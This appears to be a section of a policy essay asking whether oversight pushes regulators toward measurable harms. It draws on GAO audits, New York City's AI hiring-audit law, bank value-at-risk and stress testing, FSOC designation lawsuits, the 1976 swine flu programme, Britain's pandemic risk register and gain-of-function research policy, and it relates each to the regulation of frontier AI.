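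The laboratory results apply only partly to agencies. The participants were mostly students, who made a single decision alone and justified it to one stranger with no power over them. An agency answers for decades to several overseers who disagree with each other. Its lawyers and economists also work on each decision together, which could correct an individual's errors or make everyone more cautious. The experiments make it plausible that the form of oversight affects what officials do, but the size of the effect in an agency could be very different.

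### Auditors who ask about rare events

Some auditors push agencies to prepare for events that have never happened. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has published a High-Risk List since 1990. The list names government programmes that are vulnerable to waste or failure, or that need major reform.

In 1997 GAO added the year 2000 computer problem to its high-risk list. Many computers stored only the last two digits of a year, and engineers feared that these machines would treat 2000 as 1900 and stop working properly. No government had been through such an event, so GAO had no data on how often it led to failures. GAO divided the repair work into stages, such as listing, fixing and testing the affected systems, and reported which agencies were behind. The chairman of a House subcommittee publicly graded agencies. The federal government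 spent more than $8 billion on repairs, and few serious failures occurred. Critics still argue about how much of the spending was necessary.

GAO's usual criteria for removing a subject from its High-Risk List also suit rare dangers better than a count of harms would. GAO looks for committed leaders, enough staff and money, a plan, a way to monitor the plan, and progress in carrying it out. An agency responsible for frontier models could meet most of these criteria without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

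But the year 2000 problem was unusually easy to audit. Everyone knew the date, engineers understood the fault, and they could test for it by setting a computer's clock forward. An auditor checking whether an agency had made loss of control less likely would have no such test. GAO has also added some subjects to its list only after a disaster. It added financial regulation in January 2009, months after the banking crisis peaked, and federal leadership in public health emergencies in January 2022, two years into the Covid-19 pandemic, though it had criticised preparations for health emergencies earlier. The list shows that auditing need not favour countable harms, but it isn't evidence that auditors usually spot the uncounted ones in time.

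### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 suggests that agencies do not naturally favour measurable harms, since bias in hiring software is measurable but does not seem to be among the best-policed AI problems. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated hiring tools have had to pay for an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. Auditors compare how often the software selects people of different races and sexes, but the law does not ban a tool that does badly.

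For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audits for 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants for 13 (3%). Nobody knows how many of the others broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of staff. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would have to publish an audit.

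Nearly all the published audits reported selection ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb for detecting discrimination. A tool that passes women at three-fifths the rate of men, as in the earlier example, would have a ratio of 0.6. An employer with that result has a strong reason not to publish it, because doing so could invite a discrimination case that costs far more than the fine. The harm can be measured in principle, but the law left most of the evidence with employers.

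The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, but applicants who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain. In December 2025 the office of the New York State Comptroller, the state's elected chief auditor, published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors reviewed the same number and found 17 possible violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose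 that they used AI or did not post an audit, according to a comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

Weak enforcement of this law is evidence against a simple version of the claim that accountability demands push agencies toward measurable harms. The harm received little attention even though it was measurable and had a statute written specifically for it. A complaint-based system and a poorly written definition were enough to keep the department's caseload low.

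The audit does, however, show how agencies could come to favour measurable harms. The state's auditors could embarrass the department because they could check companies one by one and count what it had missed. They could not have used this method on an agency that had overlooked a way for a frontier model to escape control. The department has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. If it moves inspectors to hiring software as a result, the audit will have directly shifted effort towards a measurable AI harm.

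It would still not show a shift away from catastrophic risks, since the department has no responsibility for frontier models. The department would have to take the inspectors from its other work protecting consumers and workers, much of which is also measurable. State auditors have since examined the city's own use of AI and criticised its reliance on agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

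## Financial regulation before and after the 2008 crisis

Bank supervisors have tried regulating on the basis of both measurable and speculative harms. Before 2008, they relied heavily on value-at-risk, a statistic that banks calculated from recent trading records. After the crisis, legislators told them to prepare for hypothetical disasters that officials devise. Companies have challenged the newer approach in court, mostly where it costs a particular company money.

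### Value-at-risk

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a set of investments should have only a small, specified chance of exceeding over a given period. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $10 million, it expects to lose more than that on one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year.

Suppose a bank calculates its VaR from its last 500 trading days. It ranks the days from worst to best and takes the loss on the sixth-worst, because five days, or 1%, were worse. If that loss was $10 million, its VaR is $10 million, whether it lost $11 million or $500 million on each of the five worse days.

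The bank then starts selling insurance against a market collapse. Customers pay it $1 million a day. A collapse would cost it $2 billion and happens on average once in 2,500 trading days (about ten years). There is an 82% chance that the last 500 days include no collapse. In that case, the new business adds $1 million to each day's result in the record, and VaR falls to $9 million. The bank looks safer by this measure even though it has taken on a possible loss 200 times its old VaR.

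Many banks fitted a bell curve to their records, which made large losses seem even less likely. In August 2007, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs said the firm was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. On a bell curve, even one such day should not occur in the lifetime of the universe, so the curve was plainly wrong.

In 1996, the Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors from leading economies agree on common standards, let large banks use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses. Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Banks could base these models on as little as one year of data. The committee did not fully trust the models, so it multiplied their results by at least three and also made banks run stress tests. But tripling a figure from a calm year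 still gives a small figure. For the bank in the example, $27 million would cover little of a $2 billion loss. VaR was only part of the problem in 2008, because older, cruder rules covered ordinary loans.

### Why supervisors adopted it

Banks invented value at risk (VaR) to give executives a single daily figure for the risk their traders were taking, and J.P. Morgan published its method in 1994. The Basel Committee had proposed its own standard formula in 1993, but banks objected that their models were better, and the committee agreed to let them use those models. Financial theory also helped VaR gain acceptance, since economists had long used bell curves to describe market prices.

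The usual accountability demands explain little of this. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank and a leading bank supervisor, did not have to send its rules to OIRA. Supervisors did much of their work confidentially, and banks rarely sued them.

Adair Turner became chairman of Britain's Financial Services Authority in September 2008 and published a review of the crisis the following March. He criticised value-at-risk (VaR) models for relying on short periods of recent data. He also blamed the authority's earlier belief that markets mostly correct themselves, and described a political climate that favoured light regulation. British law had also required the authority to publish cost-benefit analyses of its rules and to consider the country's competitiveness, and these duties may have added to the pressure to regulate lightly.

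Accountability may have helped keep VaR in place once regulators adopted it. A supervisor can count the days on which a bank's losses exceeded its VaR and confront the bank with the result, but can't use a similar count to check a warning of a nationwide fall in house prices. This fits Porter's account of exposed officials. Still, the order of events suggests that the banks and the economic theory of the time mattered more.

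### Scenarios without frequencies

After the crisis, the Basel Committee first required banks to also calculate VaR using data from a period of severe losses. It later decided to replace VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. Expected shortfall would be higher for five losses of $500 million than for five of $11 million, but it still does not reflect a collapse that is not in the data.

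Legislators made a bigger change by giving regulators macroprudential mandates, which are duties to protect the financial system as a whole and not just individual firms. Britain gave this job to a committee of the Bank of England. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set up the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, and required the Fed to run annual stress tests.

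A stress test estimates whether a bank would survive a hypothetical disaster. US officials first used one in 2009, when Michael Barr, who later joined the Fed's board, was at the Treasury. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, Barr (2025) calls it an improvised measure to restore confidence in the banks. The test covered 19 banks and found that ten needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital.

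The Fed now writes a new scenario each year and estimates how much each bank would lose in it. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). If the losses would reduce a bank's capital from 12% of its risk-adjusted assets to 8%, the bank must hold a buffer of four percentage points, plus a year of planned dividends, on top of a basic minimum of 4.5%.

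Regulators can run a bank stress test without estimating how likely its scenario is. The Fed insists that its scenarios are not forecasts, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. But it does use past data to estimate the losses in a scenario, because earlier recessions show roughly how many borrowers default when unemployment rises. A regulator could write a scenario in which a frontier model escapes its developer's control, but there would be no earlier cases from which to estimate the damage.

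### Three court cases

The first major defeat for a financial regulator after Dodd-Frank was over corporate board elections, not financial crises. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave some large, long-term shareholders the right to put their own candidates for a company's board on its official ballot. By statute, the SEC must consider how its rules affect efficiency, competition and the raising of capital. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule, finding that the SEC had neither estimated some of the costs, such as what companies would spend on opposing these candidates, nor explained why it could not. The judges also thought the SEC had relied too much on weak evidence that the rule would improve companies' performance.

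The SEC responded by hiring many more economists, according to *The Trump Administration Seeks to Paralyze Agencies* (Hall, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Better Markets. Oversight evidently changed how the agency spent its budget, but Hall gives no evidence that it also changed which subjects the agency chose to regulate.

The same court was more lenient in *Investment Company Institute v. CFTC* (2013). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, had required more investment funds to register and report data, partly to help regulators spot growing risks. The funds' trade association objected that the agency had not quantified how much this data would help prevent future crises. The court upheld the rule, saying that "the law does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable". The agency's statute required it to consider costs and benefits, and the court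 accepted a written discussion of them without figures. This is the most useful of the three precedents for an AI regulator that wants developers to report information.

The third case concerned MetLife. FSOC can place a financial company that is not a bank under the Fed's supervision if its distress "could" threaten the country's financial stability. At least two-thirds of the council's voting members must agree, including the Treasury secretary. FSOC designated four companies: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and the lending arm of General Electric. MetLife sued in January 2015, accusing the council of "unsupported guesswork", Courthouse News reported.

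Judge Rosemary Collyer cancelled FSOC's designation of MetLife in March 2016 for two reasons. FSOC had abandoned standards in its own guidance, in particular by not analysing how vulnerable MetLife was to financial distress, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016). The Associated Press reported that she also called it unreasonable for FSOC to ignore what the designation would cost the company. On costs, she relied on the previous year's *Michigan v. EPA* decision.

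Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling demands. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2016) argued that it does not require a cost-benefit analysis, only some consideration of whether designation might itself do harm. The judge's other reason could restrict regulators more. FSOC had assumed that MetLife was in distress and asked what would follow, as a stress test does, but had not examined what might cause the distress. It lost on this point because its own guidance had promised to do so, and it could rewrite that guidance. The ruling came from a trial court and does not bind other judges. The government appealed but dropped the appeal after President Trump took office, and none of the four companies is still designated, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026).

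### How FSOC's guidance keeps changing

FSOC adopted new guidance in 2019, under President Trump, and removed the main changes in 2023, under President Biden. In March 2026, under Trump again, it proposed restoring most of them. The proposal in the Federal Register (2026) explains the differences.

| | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must first try to deal with a risky activity across the whole market | Yes | No | Yes |
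| Must do a cost-benefit analysis before designating a company | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must assess how likely the company is to get into distress | Yes | No | Yes |
| What counts as a threat | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial harm to the financial system's ability to support the economy | Severe damage to the economy |

The proposal requires less quantification than this table may suggest. FSOC would quantify the costs and benefits it can reasonably estimate and also consider those it cannot. Because company failures are hard to predict, it would not have to find that distress was reasonably likely. But it would count possible harm to economic growth as a cost of designation, and it treats burdensome regulation as a possible source of financial instability.

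Jonathan Gould, the head of a federal banking regulator and a member of FSOC, welcomed the cost-benefit test, saying it would show whether supervising a company like a bank would reduce the danger. He acknowledged at the meeting that he had worked on MetLife's case as a private lawyer, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. Opponents, including Americans for Financial Reform in *FSOC's Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Designations* (2026), say the changes would weaken the council's power over large insurers, mortgage lenders and private equity firms. FSOC was still working on the final version in mid-July, according to the Treasury Department's *READOUT* (2026).

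Designations can pass a cost-benefit test. Hall puts the cost of the 2008 crisis at over $20 trillion. A designation that cost $1 billion a year would pay for itself by reducing the yearly chance of another such crisis by one in 20,000. When FSOC pressed the SEC in 2012 to tighten the rules for money market funds, it similarly argued that even a modest reduction in the probability or severity of a crisis would bring considerable benefits. A company could still ask for evidence that designating it would achieve that reduction.

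Removing the test did not lead to new designations either, at least at first. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a group of inspectors general, covers December 2019 to July 2024. FSOC's designations committee never met in that period, although its charter required quarterly meetings. FSOC explained that it had not identified any company to designate. The 2023 guidance was in force for only about the last eight months of the period, but the long inactivity suggests that the council's willingness to act mattered at least as much as the formal test.

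The auditors noticed the missing meetings, which anyone could count, and suggested changing the charter to require meetings only when a company was under in-depth review. They had also set out to judge whether the guidance was good enough to deal with threats to the financial system, but reached no conclusion because FSOC was about to replace the guidance. They reported that member agencies thought FSOC could do its job without the committee, and that two other committees met regularly to look for risks.

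### Should banks see the test in advance?

In December 2024 the Fed said it would revise its stress tests. Banking and business groups sued that month, arguing that the Fed broke the Administrative Procedure Act by keeping its models largely secret, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*. In October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing the models and inviting comments on them. Michelle Bowman, its head of supervision, said the tests had produced unreasonable swings in banks' requirements from year to year and given banks no meaningful way to appeal. She regretted that the board had acted only after a lawsuit, the ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported.

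If Bowman is right, the threat of judicial review changed a regulator's behaviour before any court had ruled. Her case for disclosure is also serious, because the test determines how much capital a bank must hold, and banks cannot find mistakes in a model they are not allowed to see.

Barr cast the only vote against the Fed's proposed stress test changes. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that the Fed would choose milder models and that the test would become "ossified". He also expected banks to game the test, for example by making more of a certain type of loan when they know the model underestimates its losses. In an earlier speech, he had compared full disclosure to handing out an exam in advance, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*.

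Before 2008, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant mortgage companies, tested their capital with a model that it had published as a formal rule. The economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found that the regulator never re-estimated the model while the rule was in force, and that the model assumed too mild a fall in house prices. The government had to take over both companies in September 2008. Formal rulemaking makes a model slower to change, but this regulator could have updated its figures and did not.

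In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) left banks' stress-test buffers unchanged until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones with models that had been through public comment. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, called this the stagnation he had warned about, because it froze the buffers at outdated levels. One delay during a transition is only slight evidence that the tests will stagnate permanently.

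The Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by six votes to one. Each year it will invite comments on the scenarios and models, and it will average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The averaging starts in 2028, and the Fed expects the changes together to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without much effect on their overall level (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). Senator Elizabeth Warren had objected to making the requirements more predictable, saying that "certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide" (quoted in Banking Dive).

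The Fed still does not have to assign a probability to each of its scenarios. The risk is that several years of comments, mostly from banks, will push the scenarios towards past recessions, because those are the easiest to defend.

### Guesses with numbers and guesses without

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation* (2015), the legal scholar John Coates examined six major financial rules, including bank capital requirements and the Volcker Rule, which limits banks' trading for their own profit. He concluded that precise and reliable analysis of such rules is not feasible and that the numbers amount to "guesstimation". Analysts have poor data, cannot easily separate a rule's effects from other changes in the economy, and depend on the same disputed models that central banks use to set interest rates. Coates objects to laws that would make regulators quantify costs and benefits and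 let judges decide whether they had done it well enough, but not to thinking about costs and benefits.

In 2010 the Basel Committee estimated that raising bank capital requirements by one percentage point would reduce a country's yearly output by about 0.09%. Whether the increase is worthwhile depends on the cost of a banking crisis. The committee gave three estimates of that cost, based on different assumptions about how much lasting damage a crisis does.

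| Lasting damage from a crisis | Total cost, as a share of one year's output | Cut in the yearly chance of a crisis needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 0.47 percentage points |
| Moderate | 63% | 0.14 percentage points |
| Large | 158% | 0.06 percentage points |

The highest cost estimate is eight times the lowest, which supports Coates. But banking crises had struck a typical country about once every 20 to 25 years, a yearly chance of 4% to 5%. Even on the least favourable estimate, the extra capital would have to remove only about a tenth of that risk to justify its cost, so the estimates are useful to a regulator despite being rough.

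Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl argued for this kind of calculation in two papers from 2013 and 2014. They consider finance well suited to cost-benefit analysis because most effects are already measured in money and markets produce a great deal of data. In their view, regulators who refuse to quantify are still guessing, but nobody else can see the guess. Masur and Posner, objecting to Coates, say they do not understand what it could mean to weigh costs and benefits without quantifying them.

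People often make such judgments, as a judge does when choosing a prison sentence. But Posner and his co-authors are right that a stated guess is easier to criticise than a hidden one. Coates worries that a company can attack each of the guess's assumptions in court and needs to defeat only one. A regulator could safely publish rough estimates if judges were as lenient about them as the *Investment Company Institute* court was about missing ones, but after *Business Roundtable* its lawyers could not count on that.

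Hall is harsher, calling cost-benefit analysis a weapon that the financial industry uses against regulation. Companies can easily price compliance with a rule, but nobody can count the frauds and crises it prevents. Companies also hold much of the data and can choose what to share. Analysts usually assess one rule at a time, even though it may take several rules together to prevent a crisis. Hall adds that regulators weaken rules in advance to avoid being sued, which is the anticipation that critics of oversight describe, but he does not count such cases.

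His prediction of "regulatory paralysis" is less convincing, since he also reports that regulators issued hundreds of rules under Dodd-Frank. For most of that period, however, independent agencies such as the SEC did not have to send their rules to the White House for review. An executive order of February 2025 extended that requirement to them, so the earlier record may be a poor guide to future rulemaking.

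### When the rule falls on a named company

Financial regulators can act on dangers whose frequency they do not know if a statute tells them to. Congress ordered the Fed to run stress tests, and the Fed has never had to prove that a scenario with 10% unemployment is likely. Congress also gave FSOC power over companies whose distress "could" threaten the system, but that power has fallen out of use. This is partly because FSOC singled out companies by name. MetLife had a strong reason to sue, could point to its own costs, and could ask why FSOC had picked it and only two other insurers. Similarly, the lawsuit over stress tests concerned requirements that the Fed sets for each bank separately.

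Even a rule that applied to every developer of frontier AI models would fall on only a few wealthy companies, each with as much reason to sue as MetLife had. Congress could make the rule easier to defend by writing the duty to test into the statute, but it did this for banks only after the 2008 crisis.

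## Pandemic preparedness and research on dangerous pathogens

Few decisions about pandemic planning reach a judge, whereas banks and insurers fight financial rules in court. The officials responsible for pandemic planning answer mainly to ministers, legislators and the press, and sometimes to a public inquiry after a disaster. This scrutiny has led them to pay more attention to speculative dangers in some cases and less in others.

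### The 1976 swine flu programme

Early in 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, a US Army base in New Jersey, came down with flu. Harvey Fineberg told WNYC Studios that one of them left his sickbed to join a forced march, collapsed and died. Tests found a swine flu virus of the type then blamed for the pandemic of 1918–19.

*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study written for the US health department, reconstructs what followed. In March, David Sencer, the director of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), sent his superiors a memo proposing that the government vaccinate almost the whole population. He described a pandemic as a strong possibility, gave no probability and demanded a decision within two weeks. President Ford announced the programme that month.

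Starting in October, clinics vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. In December the government stopped the programme because some of those vaccinated had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis and occasionally death. Researchers later estimated about one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations.

According to *Reflections*, the book's concluding chapter, Sencer and the assistant secretary for health, Theodore Cooper, were proud that they had refused to put a number on the danger. Doctors of their generation thought it unprofessional to give laymen estimates that they could not call scientific. Some of the scientists involved did estimate the probability of an epidemic, but only as a favour to a colleague who was writing a paper. By July no further outbreak had appeared, but a pandemic was still possible, so without an estimate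 Ford had no grounds for changing course. If the experts had said 10% in March, he could have asked in July whether they still believed it.

Accountability pushed officials towards the speculative danger. Sencer's memo could have leaked at any time, and a television reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that even a hint that someone was blocking it would have been a big story. It was also an election year. One of the CDC's advisers reasoned that public health could suffer avoidable harm only if a pandemic came and there was no programme, which left out the harm the vaccine might do.

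Neustadt and Fineberg put this harm at about one death per two million vaccinations, or some 20 deaths among 40 million people. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 100,000 Americans and vaccinating people in advance would have saved half of them. Counting only deaths, the programme was worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above 20 in 50,000, or 1 in 2,500. But the government could instead have made the vaccine and stored it until an outbreak. Sceptical state officials later said they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of one. If waiting would still have saved 45,000 of the 50,000 lives, vaccinating early would have saved only 5,000 more, and was worthwhile only if the chance of a pandemic was above 1 in 250.

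Sencer's memo combined the urgent decision to make the vaccine with the decision to inject it, which could wait. Neustadt and Fineberg would have separated the two and set a public trigger for vaccination, such as a second outbreak of a given size. They also recommend asking what evidence would make officials change course and what they would do instead, which one of the CDC's advisers had asked in vain. In 1977, Congress's auditors similarly recommended that the department set points at which to reconsider any programme based on very limited data.

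### What the false alarm cost

Sencer lost his job in early 1977. Joseph Califano, the new health secretary, recalls in an introduction to Neustadt and Fineberg's study that he had two weeks after taking office to decide whether to release flu vaccine that the department had withheld because of Guillain–Barré syndrome. The CDC had been one of the last federal agencies that reporters trusted, and Neustadt and Fineberg expected people to accuse it of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new.

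They concluded that the government should not vaccinate the whole population against flu until a strain had proved dangerous: "Somewhere in the world, some people have to die." This rule is defensible for flu if a vaccine is ready and the virus takes months to arrive, but not for a danger that might come without warning.

The government's next flu programme, in 1978, was much smaller and covered mainly people at high risk. Neustadt and Fineberg thought it might have been small partly by accident, because nobody had settled who would pay if the vaccine injured people. The US government returned to mass vaccination in 2009, when another swine flu spread around the world, and vaccinated tens of millions of people. Because that epidemic was already spreading, the 2009 programme doesn't show whether officials would again have acted on a possibility alone.

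### Britain's risk register

A national risk register is a government's list of emergencies that might strike the country. Britain has published one since 2008, based on a classified assessment that scores each danger by likelihood and impact. Officials used written criteria, which an auditor could have checked. From 2005 until just before Covid-19, they described pandemic influenza as the country's most significant civil emergency risk.

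*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), from the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners assessed each risk using a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a challenging but plausible version of the emergency. For influenza, they had past pandemics to draw on. A 2018 briefing for the incoming health secretary put the yearly chance of a flu pandemic at 3%, because there had been three in the twentieth century.

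Other new diseases had no such record. In 2013 the government's expert committee on dangerous pathogens said an outbreak was likely, but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The health department then based its scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, which other countries had contained with measures such as contact tracing and quarantine.

| Assessment | Deaths in the influenza scenario | Deaths in the scenario for other new diseases |
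|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The experts had declined to estimate the impact, but officials took a figure of a few hundred deaths from the nearest outbreak they could count and put it in the planning documents. This is close to counting an unquantified benefit as zero. Other planners inferred that they only needed to prepare for a flu pandemic. The episode is good evidence that a scoring system can favour measurable harms, even if nobody using it intends to.

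Planners left out non-flu pandemics because they assumed that influenza could represent all pandemics. Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit responsible, also told the Inquiry that it did not have the staff to prepare several pandemic scenarios. The system's cut-off for unlikely events probably wasn't to blame. In 2014 and 2016, planners dropped any risk with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring within five years. Even a non-flu pandemic that struck only once in 10,000 years would have had a 1 in 2,000 chance, ten times the cut-off.

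The scenario affected what planners tried to achieve as well as which disease they studied. It described what influenza would do before the government took any countermeasures, and the national strategy of 2011 treated those deaths as more or less inevitable. The strategy assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those would die, or about 837,500 people in a population of 67 million. It aimed to prepare the country to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks, but said little about preventing deaths and nothing about suppressing the virus. In 2013 and again in 2014, the government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, complained that officials used the assessment much more to plan for handling emergencies than for preventing them.

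Between 2008 and 2019, the assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS. Hallett asked for it, received no such plan and was not satisfied that it had ever existed. This fits Power's warning about audits, that compliance records can gradually stop reflecting the real work.

In February 2016, British officials also rehearsed for a large outbreak of MERS, which is caused by another coronavirus. They listed 12 actions to take, including preparing a briefing on how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people. Nobody was assigned the actions, and the briefing never appeared. That October, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a flu pandemic simulation. They concluded that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic and identified 22 lessons. By June 2020, 14 of the lessons had still not been fully implemented.

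Exercise Cygnus, the UK's 2016 pandemic influenza exercise, is evidence against a simple version of the claim that accountability demands push governments to prioritize measurable risks. Influenza was the best-quantified and highest-ranked pandemic risk on the national risk register, and ministers knew about it, but much of the preparation still did not get done.

Hallett wrote with the benefit of hindsight. Experts throughout the Western world had ranked influenza as the greatest pandemic risk, and she agrees that it still is. But she rejects the claim that Covid-19 was a black swan, because SARS and MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. In 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) had added "Disease X", an unknown pathogen, to its list of research priorities.

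### What the Inquiry asked for

Hallett blames a lack of outside scrutiny. England's Local Government Association did not learn of the MERS exercise until 2022, and it obtained the Cygnus report only because another body had gone to court. She recommended that the government publish the results of its exercises and report on its preparedness to Parliament at least every three years. The reports would compare the costs and benefits of accepting each risk with those of acting on it. Ministers would then have to justify inaction, something Livermore complains that reviewers rarely ask agencies to do.

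She also wanted planners to consider a range of scenarios and give less weight to likelihood. The second part is debatable. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* says that Mark Sedwill, a former head of the civil service, told the Inquiry the government had been slow in early 2020 because it thought too much about whether the worst case would occur and too little about what was likely to happen. Planners need unlikely scenarios when they decide what to build in advance, but once an outbreak has begun they also need a best estimate of what will happen.

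In its January 2025 response, the UK Government (2025) agreed that planning should not rest on a single scenario, but kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for general emergency capabilities. It promised to pilot, by 2026, a method of assessing risks by how prepared the country is instead of how likely they are. In a June update, the UK Government (2025) marked the recommendation on reports to Parliament as closed. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to a dashboard that tracks progress. Tracking alone may not achieve much, since officials had also kept a table of the unfinished lessons from Cygnus.

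The Inquiry's later reports cover what the government did after the virus arrived. The second, published in November 2025, cited modelling which suggested that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. In its response, the UK Government (2026) acknowledged findings that ministers had acted too slowly and had failed to turn scientific advice into coherent policy. *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care* (Marsden, 2026) summarises the sixth report, published in October 2026, which found that social care had been an "afterthought" at the start of the pandemic. Cygnus had identified social care as a weakness more than three years before the pandemic. The sixth report also found that restrictions on visiting care homes, though intended as a precaution, did "immense" harm.

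### US funding for research on dangerous pathogens

Some scientists alter pathogens in ways that could make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. People often call this gain-of-function research, although the term also covers much harmless work. Supporters say the results help scientists spot dangerous strains and design vaccines. Critics fear that an accident or theft could start a pandemic.

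In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for such research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It acted after a summer of safety lapses at government laboratories, which had mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples and found forgotten vials of smallpox. The pause halted 21 projects, though the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, later let ten resume.

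No agency had shown how likely such research was to cause a pandemic, but the White House could still pause it because the government was paying for the work. It did not have to write a regulation, send OIRA a cost-benefit analysis or prepare to defend a rule in court. But the pause could not bind privately funded laboratories, which the White House asked to join voluntarily. Withholding funding would give a government little leverage over AI developers, since companies pay for most frontier models themselves.

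In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year's work on a dangerous, transmissible flu virus in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic, which meant an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year of such work. The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose experiments had helped start the dispute over such research, replied that an infection would escape from his laboratory and spread less than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of more than three million. Lipsitch and Inglesby relied on past accident rates, while Fouchier gave much more credit to his laboratory's extra precautions.

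The government commissioned a risk-benefit study from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which delivered about 1,000 pages in December 2015. Gryphon had too little data on laboratory accidents and human error to rely on absolute probabilities, so it mainly compared altered pathogens with unaltered ones. Critics objected that a relative figure does not show whether a risk is acceptable. An experiment that makes a pandemic five times as likely matters little if the original chance was one in a billion, but a great deal if it was one in a thousand. Gryphon also described the benefits mostly in words, so readers could not calculate whether they outweighed the risks.

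The government's advisers concluded in 2016 that a small share of this research was risky enough to need extra oversight, and in December 2017 the health department ended the pause. Under its new framework, a panel would review certain projects before the department funded them and consider whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. The framework set no numerical limit. The panel reviewed only a few projects over the next five years, and congressional auditors warned that the department had not made clear which research the framework covered.

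In May 2024 the White House published a policy covering more pathogens than before and every federal agency that funds research on them. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days. The order also ended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it elsewhere at least until a new policy was ready. That summer the NIH told scientists to suspend dozens of projects, including research on tuberculosis. The White House missed its September deadline for the new policy.

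Delay usually helps opponents of a restriction, because an unfinished rule restricts nobody. Under the order, delay instead prolonged the restriction, because the suspension continued as long as officials had not written the policy.

### Oversight, money, attention and imagination

Oversight explains only part of this record. The British figure of 200 deaths is the clearest sign of a tilt toward measurable harms, but outsiders had little part in producing it. Officials scored the risks in a classified document, and no court or auditor had demanded a number. They apparently wanted to compare very different emergencies on one scale, and might have done so without oversight. In the United States, the request for a risk-benefit study did not stop the government from acting, because the pause came first.

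Shortages of money and staff harmed British planning generally. The board set up after Cygnus did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials moved to planning for a no-deal exit from the European Union. But these shortages also held back work on influenza, so they can't by themselves explain why planners prepared less for other diseases. It's also not clear that preparation was unaffordable. Hallett cites an estimate that Covid-19 will cost the government more than £376 billion. If a similar pandemic happens once a century, measures that cut the cost by a tenth would be worth about £376 million a year.

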